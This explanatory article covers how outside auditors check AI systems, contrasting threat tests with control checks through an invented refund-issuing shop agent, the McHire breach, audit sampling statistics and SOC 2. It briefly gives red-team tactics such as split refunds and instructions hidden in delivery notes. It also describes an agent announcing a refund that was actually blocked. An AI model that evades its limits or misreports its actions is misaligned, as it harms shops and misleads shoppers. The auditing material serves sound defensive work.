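# What outside auditors of AI systems should check besides specific threats: governance, data handling and limits on behaviour

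## Two kinds of outside check on an AI system

An AI audit examines an AI system, or the company behind it, and ends in a report other people can use. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) dates AI auditing as a research field to 2014 and connects it with the older practices of reviewing how firms develop software, testing computational models, and certifying the safety of consumer goods. An outside auditor, or outside tester, is a person or body independent of the company that built or runs the system. There is not full agreement on what such an auditor should examine.

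Larkspur, an invented company, sells a customer-service agent to online shops. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools as well as producing text. Larkspur's agent answers shoppers' questions, looks up orders and issues refunds. Larkspur rents the underlying language model from a large developer. An outsider might ask whether a user can trick the agent into writing malicious code, and also whether Larkspur deletes customer chats after thirty days, as it promises in its privacy policy.

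The question about malicious code calls for a threat-specific test, which establishes whether a system enables a specific harm or whether someone can make the system cause it. The question about deletion calls for a baseline control check. A control is a rule, process or technical mechanism meant to keep a risk within a limit. A baseline control check establishes whether the general controls that any responsible operator needs, whatever the threat, are in place and working. For example, deleting old chats protects shoppers from both hackers and nosy employees, so Larkspur doesn't need to predict which threat it will face.

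### How the two differ

A tester looking for malicious code types requests to the agent and reads its responses. These reveal hardly anything about whether data has been deleted. If asked about old chats, the agent may well reply that they are gone, but that reply isn't evidence, because the chats are stored in a database, in its backups, and perhaps in an analytics tool connected years ago. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) takes a rule from aerospace that applies here, that a fault in the whole system needs a test of the whole system. AI practice tends to focus on the model instead. In a count the paper cites, more than 57% of "responsible AI" measures targeted the model and 3% targeted the full system.

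The criteria, meaning the written requirements against which an auditor judges the findings, differ too. For deletion they already exist, since Larkspur's own policy says thirty days. For malicious code, somebody has to decide what counts, including whether a textbook fragment or one success in a thousand attempts is enough. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, advises evaluators to set the threshold of concern before they run the test, so that they can't choose it after seeing the result. A control check can be as specific as a threat test. Bogen arranges inquiries on a scale from exploratory to specific, and both questions about Larkspur belong towards the specific end. Baseline work becomes broad only because there are so many such questions to ask.

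A threat test produces a record of attempts and outcomes, while a control check draws on company records, system settings and interviews. The two checks also suit different people. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand model behaviour and attacks, from assurance professionals, who know governance and internal controls. Desai argues that neither background qualifies a person to assess everything.

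Audit findings also go out of date at different speeds. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, rate these speeds for frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level. Findings about a model go out of date fastest, because of new model versions and new jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals). Findings about logging, monitoring and access control last longer, and findings about decision rights and oversight last longest. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and there is reason to doubt the last one. The same paper reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025, and growth like that can disrupt reporting lines well before the next yearly audit. The ordering is still plausible. Brundage, Dreksler and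 colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they reserve periodic deep review for matters that change more slowly, such as governance and safety culture.

If the agent passes the malicious-code test, the testers have shown that they could not get malicious code out of that version with the skill and time they had. A better attacker might. If Larkspur passes the deletion check, the auditor has grounds to believe that chats were deleted on time, but only for the systems, sites, period and criteria that the audit covered. The auditor has learnt nothing about what the agent will write when someone provokes it. Desai worries that customers will mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system. She runs a firm that sells this kind of assurance, so she has an interest in stricter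 rules for assessors, but her worry is fair and applies to both kinds of check.

### Passing one and failing the other

A real hiring chatbot came close to showing the first combination, a resisted attack alongside a failed control. In June 2025 the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry examined McHire, a recruitment platform that 90% of McDonald's franchisees use, and described the results in *Would you like an IDOR with that?*, on ian.sh. Applicants chat with Olivia, a bot made by Paradox.ai. The researchers tried prompt injection, which means feeding a chatbot text meant to override its instructions, but it failed; Olivia seemed to answer only from a preset list. Computing's *McDonald's AI hiring bot exposed 64 million applicants' details* also reports that they found no such flaw. They then used a login link for Paradox.ai staff, entered 123456 as both username and password,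 and gained administrator access to a test restaurant. The software fetched each applicant's record by number, and when they lowered the number, they got a stranger's contact details. Together, the two weaknesses exposed the personal data of more than 64 million applicants.

Olivia resisted prompt injection, but the review took only a few hours and was not a thorough test. More work on the chatbot would not have uncovered the password, though routine controls would have. An expert whom Communications of the ACM consulted named the periodic rechecking of user accounts, which flags or disables dormant accounts with special privileges. Yet Paradox.ai had passed control audits. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that the company announced in 2019 that it had met two well-known security standards, ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type II. The test account had been unused since that year, and the company's annual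 penetration tests, in which hired testers try to break in, missed it every time. Paradox.ai's explanation was that in 2019 it did not hold its contractors to the same security standard. A control audit passed years ago is therefore weak evidence that the control works today.

Suppose, in the reverse case, that the auditor finds everything at Larkspur in order: the company deletes chats on day thirty, only four named people can open the rest, and every change to the agent has an approver. A user then tells the agent that he teaches a security class and needs working ransomware for a demonstration, and the agent writes it. Nobody at Larkspur broke a rule, because the company had no rule about code. Gomez and colleagues make the general point that an audit of the systems around a model can establish whether the company would detect and contain a jailbreak, but not how often jailbreaks succeed.

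The two checks still depend on each other. Suppose testers spend a week in March trying to get malicious code from Larkspur's agent and fail. Their result applies to one underlying model with one set of instructions and filters. If Larkspur keeps no version records, nobody can tell in April whether shops are still using the agent that was tested. If any engineer can switch off a filter without approval, the result stops applying once somebody does. Bogen wants assessors to disclose which version they examined, which they can hardly do when the company itself does not know. Audits of a company's controls also depend on testing. If one of Larkspur's controls is a rule that it tests for malicious code before each release, an auditor checking that rule will have to look for the test results. The auditor also needs some idea of how often the agent will misbehave to judge whether monitoring is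 strong enough.

### Three families of baseline control

Governance processes set out who makes decisions and who is responsible for the outcome. At Larkspur, a named manager approves each new version before release. Someone records the risks before the agent is given a new ability, such as issuing refunds. The company logs the agent's actions, and staff know whom to call when it goes wrong at night.

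Data handling limits govern what the company may collect, keep, share and reuse. They include the thirty-day deletion rule, the list of people who may read chats, the removal of card numbers before storage, and a ban on using one shop's conversations to train another shop's agent.

Restrictions on unwanted behaviour limit what the agent itself may do. Larkspur's agent may refund up to $100, and a person must approve anything larger. It may not give medical or legal advice or reveal one shopper's order to another, and it must hand over to a human when a shopper asks for one. How well such a limit holds depends heavily on where the company places it. A tricked agent cannot exceed the $100 ceiling if the payment software enforces it, but one successful trick may be enough to get past a ceiling that is only written in the agent's instructions.

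Checking restrictions on behaviour is similar to threat-specific testing, since an auditor does it partly by sending the agent requests. But the auditor starts from a written limit and checks whether it holds against both fraudsters and software bugs, while a threat tester starts from a harm and looks for any route to it, including routes the company has no rule about. The two kinds of check can overlap. If Larkspur wrote down that its agent must never produce malicious code, both the auditor and the threat tester would check whether it could.

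### Evaluation, audit, certification

Writers do not agree on their terms. Bogen complains that people use "audit", "evaluation", "assurance" and "red-teaming" (adversarial testing that tries to draw out bad outputs) interchangeably. Brundage and colleagues offer workable definitions. An evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that operate them. An audit is more demanding, because a qualified party must systematically examine an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its information is accurate or that it meets a standard. Running a thousand malicious-code prompts through Larkspur's agent is an evaluation, and it can become part of an audit when a qualified party uses the result to judge one of Larkspur's claims.

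Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, divide outside checks differently. They use "audit" for the examination of outcomes, mostly after deployment, and "assurance" for work that also covers the processes behind those outcomes and continues through a system's life. By their definition, much of a baseline control check would not count as an audit. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* uses the umbrella term "third-party AI assessment" instead. The choice of term matters little as long as the report makes clear what the assessor examined. The term alone is a poor guide to that, since Davis and colleagues find large gaps between AI audits and what older industries expect of an audit, including independence.

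Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that a product or organisation meets a standard. It usually rests on an audit but reports only that the standard was met. Gomez and colleagues describe internal audit as a function that reviews a company's governance, risk management and controls and reports directly to the board. Its staff usually work for the company, though the company may hire an outside firm instead. Mökander and colleagues note that internal auditors see more but run a greater risk of collusion with the people they examine, and that managers may ignore advice that threatens the business. External auditors are more independent but often have less access.

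Mökander and colleagues also proposed a three-way split that much later work follows in some form. Governance audits examine the company that develops a language model, model audits examine the model before release, and application audits examine the products that others build on it. In their scheme, a governance auditor reviews whether the organisation's structures and quality management are adequate, documents how the model was developed, and maps who is responsible for what. Brown (2026), in *AI auditing strengthens internal controls, compliance, and trust*, reports that an internal audit director at Meta makes a similar division into governance, model and functionality audits, and says that no single audit will address every type of risk. Gomez and colleagues replace the application layer with a "system" layer, which covers access controls, logging, monitoring and incident response.

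The system layer is useful because governance can look sound on paper while the underlying systems fail. Gomez and colleagues give the example of the 2017 breach at the credit bureau Equifax, which had risk registers and incident-handling policies but left known vulnerabilities unpatched, and attackers used them. The original three-way split also leaves out governance audits for companies that, like Larkspur, build on other firms' models. Mökander and colleagues considered including these audits but judged them too hard to carry out across so many scattered businesses. Under their scheme, Larkspur's agent would get an application audit, but nobody would audit the company's governance.

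### NTIA's list

In March 2024, after reviewing public comments and research, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published *Independent Evaluations*, which gave an early and broad list of what an audit of an AI system should cover. The table below paraphrases that list and adds an example from Larkspur for each entry.

| What NTIA would have an audit ask | An example at Larkspur |
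|---|---|
| Is the system fit for its purpose, and do its processes, controls and performance match the claims? | Does the agent resolve as many queries as the sales page promises? |
| Has the system reduced risks far enough, by benchmarks or in the view of independent evaluators? | How often do attempts to obtain malicious code succeed? |
| Is the data of adequate origin, quality, relevance and breadth, and under adequate governance? | Did the shops agree to this use of their chats? |
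| Does the organisation have adequate controls for consulting affected people, monitoring the system, fixing new risks and internal review? | Can a manager outside the agent team stop a release? |
| Do the documents allow an evaluator to answer these questions? | Can Larkspur show which version ran in March? |
| Has the company disclosed enough, in plain language? | Do shoppers know that they are talking to a machine? |
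| Can people question whether the outputs are justified? | Can staff explain why the agent refused a refund? |
| Does the company contribute to a database of adverse incidents? | Does Larkspur report serious failures? |

Only the entry on reducing risks plainly calls for threat-specific tests. Most of the others concern the organisation, its data and its records, and NTIA called even this list far from exhaustive. The list's weakness is that it repeatedly uses the word "adequate" without a standard that an auditor could measure against. NTIA knew that there were no agreed standards, so it called it critical that auditors disclose their scope and method. One commenter had asked for firmer audits, as close as possible to a yes-or-no inquiry, because auditors might be liable for false assurance. An auditor could answer "Does Larkspur delete chats after thirty days?" with a yes or no, but would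 need a definition of "adequate" to answer "Is Larkspur's data governance adequate?" the same way.

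## How a control is tested and what counts as evidence

Financial auditors have an established method for testing controls, and it suits a promise about chats equally well. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States, and its *AS 2201* is a standard for auditing those companies' internal controls. The *Financial Audit Manual* (2025) of the Government Accountability Office (GAO) covers audits of US federal agencies. The auditor fixes the scope, turns the promise into a testable statement, judges the design of the control, confirms that the control exists, tests how it operated over a period, records the exceptions and draws a conclusion.

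### From promise to conclusion

Larkspur's auditor might include in the scope every system that held shoppers' chats from 1 January to 30 June, at Larkspur and at its suppliers, and use the thirty-day promise as the criterion. If the scope omits a system, old chats can remain there without affecting the result. If one deletion program serves Larkspur's European and American servers, the auditor can treat all the chats as one population. If each region's engineers run their own program, GAO would have the auditor draw a separate sample in each region, because a clean result in Dublin doesn't show that the program in Ohio works.

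The promise "we delete customer chats after thirty days" is too vague to test. The thirty days could run from the first message or the last, and an engineer might be able to restore a chat that support staff can no longer see. The auditor settles these points before looking at any data, perhaps with this statement: thirty days after the last message, no readable copy of the chat remains in any system that Larkspur or its suppliers run, unless a named manager has recorded a legal reason to keep it. Any chat that breaks this statement is an exception. Without agreed criteria, two competent people can examine the same company and disagree. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2015), a national edition of the international standard for assurance work other than financial audits and reviews, gives the example of customer satisfaction, which one assessor might measure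 by complaints resolved and another by repeat purchases within three months.

The auditor next tests design effectiveness, which is whether the control would achieve its purpose if staff carried it out as written. The PCAOB recommends a walkthrough, in which the auditor follows one transaction from its origin to the final record and questions staff along the way. At Larkspur, the auditor would follow one chat from the shopper's browser into the live database, the nightly backup, the analytics tool, and the systems of the developer whose model writes the replies. If the deletion program reaches only the live database, the control's design is ineffective even if the program runs reliably.

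The auditor then checks that the control exists outside the policy document. This means confirming that the program is installed, switched on and connected to the right database, with the limit set to 30 days and not 300. The check takes a few minutes and covers only one day. It would miss a two-week crash in March, so it cannot establish operating effectiveness, which is whether the control ran consistently through the whole period. The PCAOB therefore gives more weight to tests that cover a longer time.

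When the auditor finds an exception, the cause matters as well as the count. An expired password might stop the deletion program for a night, or an engineer might switch it off to keep data for an experiment. Both could leave the same number of old chats behind, but the engineer's decision suggests that other promises are at risk. The PCAOB accepts that a control can be effective despite an occasional deviation, since no control gives absolute assurance. If a missing record prevents the auditor from testing an item and no alternative procedure settles the matter, GAO counts the item as a deviation, because otherwise a company could improve its result by losing records. GAO also discourages auditors from enlarging a failed sample in the hope that it will then pass.

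### Ranking the evidence

The PCAOB ranks four ways of testing a control by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. From least to most, they are asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents, and re-performing the control independently. Asking staff is never enough on its own. *AS 1105*, the board's standard on evidence, adds that evidence the auditor obtains directly is generally more reliable than evidence obtained through someone else.

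For software, "documents" is too broad a category because policies, settings and logs differ considerably in their strength as evidence. The table below separates them, adds direct tests of the system, and orders the evidence from weak to strong.

| Evidence | Example at Larkspur | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Statement by staff | An engineer says that the deletion program runs every night | The engineer may be describing what ought to happen |
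| Policy document | Management has approved a thirty-day limit | Nobody may follow it |
| Configuration | The program is on, with a limit of thirty days | Someone may have corrected the setting yesterday |
| System log | The program ran on 178 of 181 nights | The log may record attempts, including failed ones, and staff may be able to edit it |
| The auditor repeats the procedure | The auditor works out independently which chats were due for deletion and compares the result with Larkspur's | The data that Larkspur supplied may be incomplete |
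| Direct test of the system | The auditor plants a chat containing an odd phrase, waits thirty-one days and searches for the phrase | The test covers one month and only the places searched |

This order is approximate. A planted chat is better evidence that deletion works than a log is, but an auditor who arrives in July cannot run that test for February, and the log may be the only evidence about that month. The PCAOB warns that people may behave differently when they know they are being observed. Direct tests have the same weakness, so Larkspur's engineers should not know which chats the auditor planted.

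Most of the evidence that regulators and industry bodies tell auditors to collect falls in the middle of this table. The *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Documentation and Evidence Request Index* lists more than ninety kinds of document that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, may request before an on-site visit. They include the retention schedule, destruction logs and certificates, data flow diagrams, a list of suppliers with the data each one holds, change logs, the breach log, penetration-test reports, and the results of tests on human reviewers. The index also lists minutes of meetings about privacy, including those of senior managers.

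Reviewing documents is sensible preparation for a visit, but it would make a weak audit on its own. A destruction certificate, for instance, is only a written statement by whoever destroyed the data. The documents are more useful when the auditor compares them with each other. If an analytics company appears on the data flow diagram but not on the supplier list, the auditor knows to look there for old chats.

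The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has written more detailed instructions for its AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of controls for AI systems, with separate versions for different kinds of company. Larkspur builds a product on another firm's model, so it would come under the *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026). For several controls, the guidelines set out a full sequence in which the auditor interviews the people responsible, obtains a complete list of the items the control applies to, checks that list against other records, and inspects a sample.

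Checking the list is the step that an inexperienced auditor is most likely to skip. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), written for companies that train models, have the auditor compare the developer's inventory of models with its training logs and deployment systems. Otherwise, a developer could keep a model out of the sample by leaving it off the inventory. Similarly, an auditor who sampled only from a list of active accounts would have missed the dormant test account that let two researchers into McHire.

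### Worked example: deleting chats

The Cloud Security Alliance gives auditors of application providers fourteen checks on data retention and deletion. These include verifying that the company has set retention periods for each category of data, covers deletion in its supplier contracts, removes expired data from its back end, and logs and reviews deletions. Under a separate entry on disposal, the auditor samples disposal requests and follows each one to completion. The fourteen checks don't set a sample size or a tolerable failure rate, so the auditor has to choose both.

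Larkspur's deletion log lists only the chats that the program found, so a sample from the log cannot include any that the program missed. The auditor needs a second list that does not depend on the program. Larkspur charges shops by the conversation, so its billing records keep the number and date of every chat without the text. The auditor takes from these records all the chats whose thirtieth day fell between 1 January and 30 June. If the billing records list 412,000 chats and the log lists 400,000, the auditor has 12,000 chats to ask about before sampling starts.

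Suppose Larkspur can account for the difference. The auditor, not Larkspur, then picks 59 chats at random from the billing list and checks whether each has a deletion entry dated within thirty days. The auditor finds entries for 58. Larkspur cannot explain the missing entry, so that chat is an exception.

A deletion entry is only Larkspur's own record, so the auditor also looks for the chats themselves. This is easy in the live database, where one query can check every chat without sampling. The auditor searches for chats older than thirty days and finds none.

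Backups take more work to check. At the auditor's request, Larkspur restores several old backups on an isolated machine, and the auditor searches them for the sampled chats and finds some. Larkspur keeps each nightly backup for ninety days, so a chat can last about 120 days, thirty in the live database and ninety more in the last backup that included it. The backup system worked as Larkspur had set it up, so the failure is one of design. Larkspur might fairly answer that every company keeps backups, and it could rewrite its policy to say so, but a new policy in July would not change what it promised shoppers in January.

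Larkspur may also have copies of chats in places that nobody thinks of as storage. The Cloud Security Alliance has auditors check the company's record of every location where it processes or backs up data. They also examine caches, which are temporary stores that speed up an application and may hold earlier prompts and answers. Auditors should also check the legal reasons for keeping a chat, because a permanent "legal hold" on all of one large shop's chats would fit the wording of the auditor's statement but defeat the purpose of the promise. For any approved departure from policy, the guidelines have the auditor look for a justification, an expiry date and a signature.

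The auditor has weaker evidence about Larkspur's suppliers. The developer of the underlying model receives every message, but Larkspur's auditor probably has no right to search the developer's servers. The auditor can read the contract, check the retention setting on Larkspur's account, read any outside audit of the developer, and ask the developer for written confirmation. The PCAOB treats evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company as more reliable than the company's own records. But the developer is vouching for its own conduct, so the auditor should give its confirmation less weight. The auditor should state in its conclusion that it searched Larkspur's systems but relied on documents for the suppliers.

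The auditor then reports that the live database passed on direct inspection, the backups failed because of their design, one deletion record was missing, and the evidence about the suppliers is weaker. A single "pass" or "fail" would hide most of this.

### How much a clean sample proves

The number 59 comes from a short calculation. Let p be the share of all chats that Larkspur failed to delete on time. One randomly chosen chat is clean with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

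(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an auditor runs n tests and sees no failures, the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate is close to 3/n for large samples, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true rate were above that bound, the auditor would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures.

| Random samples, no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per million at that rate | Chance of a clean sample if 1% really fail |
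|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11% | about 113,000 | 78% |
| 59 | 5% | about 50,000 | 55% |
| 300 | 1% | about 9,900 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | about 3,000 | under 0.01% |

The bound is an upper limit rather than an estimate, so a clean sample of 25 is consistent with either perfect deletion or one chat in ten surviving. The last column shows how easily small samples miss uncommon failures. If one chat in a hundred escapes deletion, more than half of all samples of 59 will contain no undeleted chats.

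GAO uses nearly the same figures. To test compliance with laws and contracts, it requires 58 items for 95% confidence that no more than 5% fail. The formula gives 5.03% for 58 items, so the difference is rounding. For ordinary control tests, GAO uses 90% confidence, which requires 45 items if the auditor finds no deviations, or 78 if one is allowed. Larkspur's one exception in 59 raises the upper bound on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, from 5% to about 7.8%.

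An AI auditor should be wary of borrowing these sample sizes. GAO explains that 90% confidence is generally enough for control tests because financial auditors have other evidence, including direct checks on the accounts. An auditor of an AI company may have no other evidence. The 5% tolerance is also a choice, and at Larkspur it would allow about 20,600 of the 412,000 chats to be kept longer than promised, which shoppers would probably see as breaking the promise.

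### Worked example: the refund ceiling

Larkspur also promises shops that the agent never grants a refund above $100 without approval. Like the deletion promise, this needs to be more precise, because the limit might apply to each refund or to each order, and store credit might or might not count. The auditor and Larkspur agree that an exception is any order on which the agent has paid back more than $100, in money or credit, before a named employee approved it.

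The Cloud Security Alliance's entry on security boundaries for agents fits this control closely. The auditor requests a list of the actions the agent may perform and the software interfaces it may call, verifies that technical barriers enforce those limits, reviews the defences against manipulative prompts, and inspects logs for unauthorised actions. The auditor also evaluates whether sensitive actions require confirmation at each step. The entry doesn't include trying to push the agent past its limits, although an auditor could reasonably do this when verifying the barriers.

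The auditor first checks the permission setting in the payment software and finds that the software rejects any refund above $100 that lacks an approval code. The auditor then checks who can issue the codes, who can change the limit, and whether anybody changed it between January and June. If the agent's own account can issue codes, the agent can approve its own refunds above the limit.

The auditor doesn't need to sample past refunds, because the PCAOB allows auditors to examine every item where a computer can do the work, and a short program can check 40,000 refunds as easily as 59. The auditor gets the list directly from the payment processor, so Larkspur can't edit it, then adds up the refunds on each order and looks for an earlier approval wherever the total exceeds $100. Fourteen orders fail the test. On each, the agent paid two refunds of less than $100 that together exceeded the limit,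 which was possible because the payment software checks refunds one at a time. If the limit had applied to each refund separately, the auditor would have found no exceptions, which is a good reason to agree on the definition before testing.

The auditor should also check the orders that do have approvals. The Center for Audit Quality (2019), a US group for the audit profession, warns that a sign-off by itself provides little or no evidence that a review was effective. If one Larkspur employee approved 300 refunds in ten minutes, she hardly reviewed them. The auditor can ask what she saw on the screen, how often she refused a refund, and what she did about requests that looked odd.

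Finally, the auditor tests the agent in a dummy shop connected to a dummy payment account. Some requests are for amounts at or near the ceiling ($99.99, $100 and $100.01). In others, the shopper claims that a manager has already agreed, asks for the money in two halves, switches currency, or hides an instruction in the delivery notes. The auditor scores each attempt by what the payment account paid out, because the agent's reply is unreliable. For example, the agent may announce a $140 refund that the software has just blocked. That would not breach the ceiling, but the auditor should still report it because the shopper would be waiting for money that never comes.

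How many attempts the auditor needs depends on what enforces the ceiling. If the payment software does, a few dozen well-chosen attempts and a look at the code can provide much of the evidence needed, because the software applies the same rule every time. The PCAOB likewise expects an automated control to carry less risk, provided that the general controls around it, such as limits on who can change the software, are working.

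If the ceiling is only written in the agent's instructions, the language model's response can vary each time, and a request that was refused nine times may succeed on the tenth. Even if none of 1,000 random attempts gets past the ceiling, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still 0.3%. Over a million requests for refunds above $100, that rate would allow up to about 3,000 unapproved refunds, worth more than $300,000. Moving the ceiling into the payment software would be better for Larkspur than spending more on testing.

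### When the formula fails

The figure of 3,000 assumes that the auditor's attempts are a random sample of the requests the agent will receive. For deletion, the auditor could easily draw a random sample from a complete list of chats, but no such list exists for what shoppers will type next month.

Most testers write their prompts themselves. The PCAOB says that an auditor who hand-picks items cannot project the results to the whole population, and the same applies to prompts. A thousand invented requests may be unlike real ones, which come with spelling mistakes, photographs of broken kettles and several complaints at once. The invented requests may also be too similar to each other. If they are rewordings of ten ideas, the evidence is closer to ten trials than to a thousand, and the upper bound for ten trials is 26%. Replaying a sample of real requests from the logs gives better evidence,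 although Larkspur's deletion promise means that only the last thirty days of chats should be available.

A fraudster does not choose requests at random either. Even if he did, at a failure rate of 0.3% he would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. Once he finds a wording that works, he will use it again and perhaps sell it, and the 0.3% no longer predicts his success rate. For attacks, it is more informative to report how skilled the testers were, how long they tried and what access they had. Hand-picked attacks are still valuable because a single success proves that the ceiling can fail, but a series of failed attacks does not give a failure rate.

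Changes to the agent also cut the usable sample. If the developer replaces the underlying model after 600 clean trials and the auditor runs 400 more without a failure, only those 400 count for the current agent, which gives an upper bound of about 0.75%. A change in the agent's customers matters too, because it can change the mix of requests. If a laptop shop joins a service that used to handle socks, far more of the requests will be for sums above $100.

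The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises every failure. If a script scoring the attempts catches only half of the real failures, the true upper bound is twice the calculated one.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

These calculations apply to single tests, but the reader of an audit report wants to know how far to trust the overall conclusion. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' edition of the international standard recognises two levels of assurance. In a reasonable assurance engagement, the auditor gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then states an opinion, such as that Larkspur deleted chats as promised. In a limited assurance engagement, the auditor accepts a higher risk and reports only whether they found anything to suggest that Larkspur did not. They may rely more on questions to staff, examine fewer items,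 and test few controls or none.

In a limited assurance report, "nothing came to our attention" may mean that the auditor searched the backups and found no chats, or that the auditor asked an engineer about the backups and believed the answer. Limited assurance ranges from just above inconsequential to just below reasonable assurance, so the standard requires the report to summarise what the auditor did. Reasonable assurance also falls short of certainty, because the auditor tests selectively, much of the evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive, and controls themselves have limits.

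According to the standard, auditors ordinarily cannot quantify either level of assurance, so 95% confidence in a sample of 59 is not 95% assurance about Larkspur. The sample might be sound even though the audit's scope omits the analytics tool. Limited assurance also requires clear criteria, because criteria that are unsuitable for one level are unsuitable for the other.

In a single report, Larkspur's auditor could give reasonable assurance about the live database, where a query covered every chat, and limited assurance about the suppliers, where the evidence was mostly contracts and confirmations. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) have the auditor confirm that companies buying AI services, such as the shops that use Larkspur, do not rely solely on their provider's audits. If a shop copies chats into its own sales software, for example,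 those copies lie outside the scope of Larkspur's audit, however strong the assurance. If the model's developer declines to confirm anything, the auditor may be unable to give even limited assurance about that part. The auditor must then qualify the conclusion or, if that would not be enough, give no conclusion or withdraw.

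## SOC 2 and ISO 42001: older control audits applied to AI

A small online shop cannot afford an auditor who plants chats in Larkspur's database and looks for them a month later, so it will ask Larkspur for an existing report or certificate. It will probably get a SOC 2 report, which US accountants have issued on service companies since 2011, or a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. ISO/IEC 42001 was published in 2023, but it copies the method of ISO 27001, the much older information security standard.

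### What a SOC 2 report covers

SOC stands for System and Organization Controls. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants, writes the criteria, and a licensed certified public accountant (CPA) uses them to examine a company that handles other companies' data, such as a cloud host or a payroll processor. In a SOC 2 report, the CPA gives an opinion with the same level of assurance as a financial statement audit. In *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, an April 2026 Journal of Accountancy podcast, AICPA vice president Amy Pawlicki stresses that SOC 2 is not a certification. The report also describes the system and its controls, and Pawlicki considers this description more important than any badge. AICPA restricts SOC 2 reports to readers who know enough about the system, so Larkspur's shops can ask for one but its shoppers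 will rarely see it.

The criteria fall into five categories:

- security, which covers protection against unauthorised access
- availability, which covers whether the system is up when the company has promised it will be
- processing integrity, which covers whether the system does its work completely, accurately and with authorisation
- confidentiality, which covers information that the company has undertaken to protect
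- privacy, which covers personal information

The company under examination chooses which of these the examination covers, usually after hearing what its customers want. If Larkspur chose security alone, the auditor would test passwords and check who can open the chats, but would have no reason to test the thirty-day deletion promise, which belongs under confidentiality and privacy, or the refund ceiling, which belongs under processing integrity, and Larkspur could still truthfully tell shops that it has a SOC 2 report.

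The company also decides where the system begins and ends, and it writes its own controls. The criteria are broad. For example, they require a company to restrict access to data but let it choose how, and the auditor judges whether its methods are enough. A company may also leave a supplier's controls out of the examination, which accountants call the carve-out method. Larkspur would probably carve out the developer of its underlying model, so a shop would also need the developer's own report.

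### Type 1 and Type 2

*AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* (2026), by Bright Defense, a firm that prepares companies for these examinations, describes two types of report. In a Type 1 report, the auditor assesses the design of the controls and whether they are in place on one date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also assesses whether the controls operated effectively over a period, so only a Type 2 examination could be expected to catch a two-week crash of Larkspur's deletion program.

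A new company can reasonably start with Type 1, since it has no history to test. Type 2 reports also go out of date. Pawlicki says companies should repeat the examination every year because things change. Paradox.ai had announced its Type 2 report six years before the McHire break-in. A reader should first check which months the auditor tested.

### AI criteria are still a draft

SOC 2 has no AI-specific criteria in force. The current criteria date from 2017, and the AICPA last revised their "points of focus" in 2022. A point of focus is a consideration listed under a criterion to help the company and the auditor decide whether the controls meet that criterion.

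AICPA has now proposed to change this, and asked for comments on a draft update in a news release of 28 October 2026, carried by Targeted News Service. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the draft's new points of focus cover AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning (corrupting the data that a model learns from), disclosure of AI-generated outputs, management of training data, and automated decisions. Comments close on 15 January 2027. If AICPA approves the draft, the new criteria will apply to examinations that start on or after 31 December 2027, although auditors may adopt them earlier.

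Until then, auditors can still examine AI. *AI controls for SOC 2 reports*, from the accounting firm Baker Tilly, describes fitting AI risks into the existing criteria. For example, a rule about who may change software can also apply to whoever edits the instructions of Larkspur's agent. KPMG's *The future of SOC reporting* tells auditors to consider when a company's use of AI matters to the examination, and includes data quality, model reliability and bias among the risks to monitor. The weakness is that coverage depends on the company and the auditor, so two AI companies can both have favourable reports even if only one company's auditor looked at the AI.

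The new points of focus may not fully solve this. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* says that, under AICPA's existing guidance, a company's controls need not address every point as long as they materially meet the criterion. If that rule stays in place, an auditor could give a favourable opinion on an agent whose maker has no specific control against prompt manipulation. Umesh reports that the draft also adds requirements in areas that need more attention, so the final text could be stricter.

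A second AICPA proposal, which may matter as much to readers, would update the rules on how a company describes its system, as O'Bannon (2026) reported in November in *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*. A shop would use that description to find out whether the examination included Larkspur's agent or only the website around it. Bramwell (2026) reported in October, in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, that AICPA has also formed a partnership to pair SOC 2 with AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents that adds testing.

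### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for management systems in organisations that develop, provide or use AI. In ISO standards, a management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to set goals, check whether it is meeting them and correct itself. The main clauses are compulsory. Senior managers must adopt an AI policy, and the organisation must assess its AI risks, assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and society, audit itself, and correct the problems it finds.

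An annex then lists 38 controls in nine groups. The examples in this table are invented.

| Group of controls | Number | What an auditor might look for at Larkspur |
|---|---|---|
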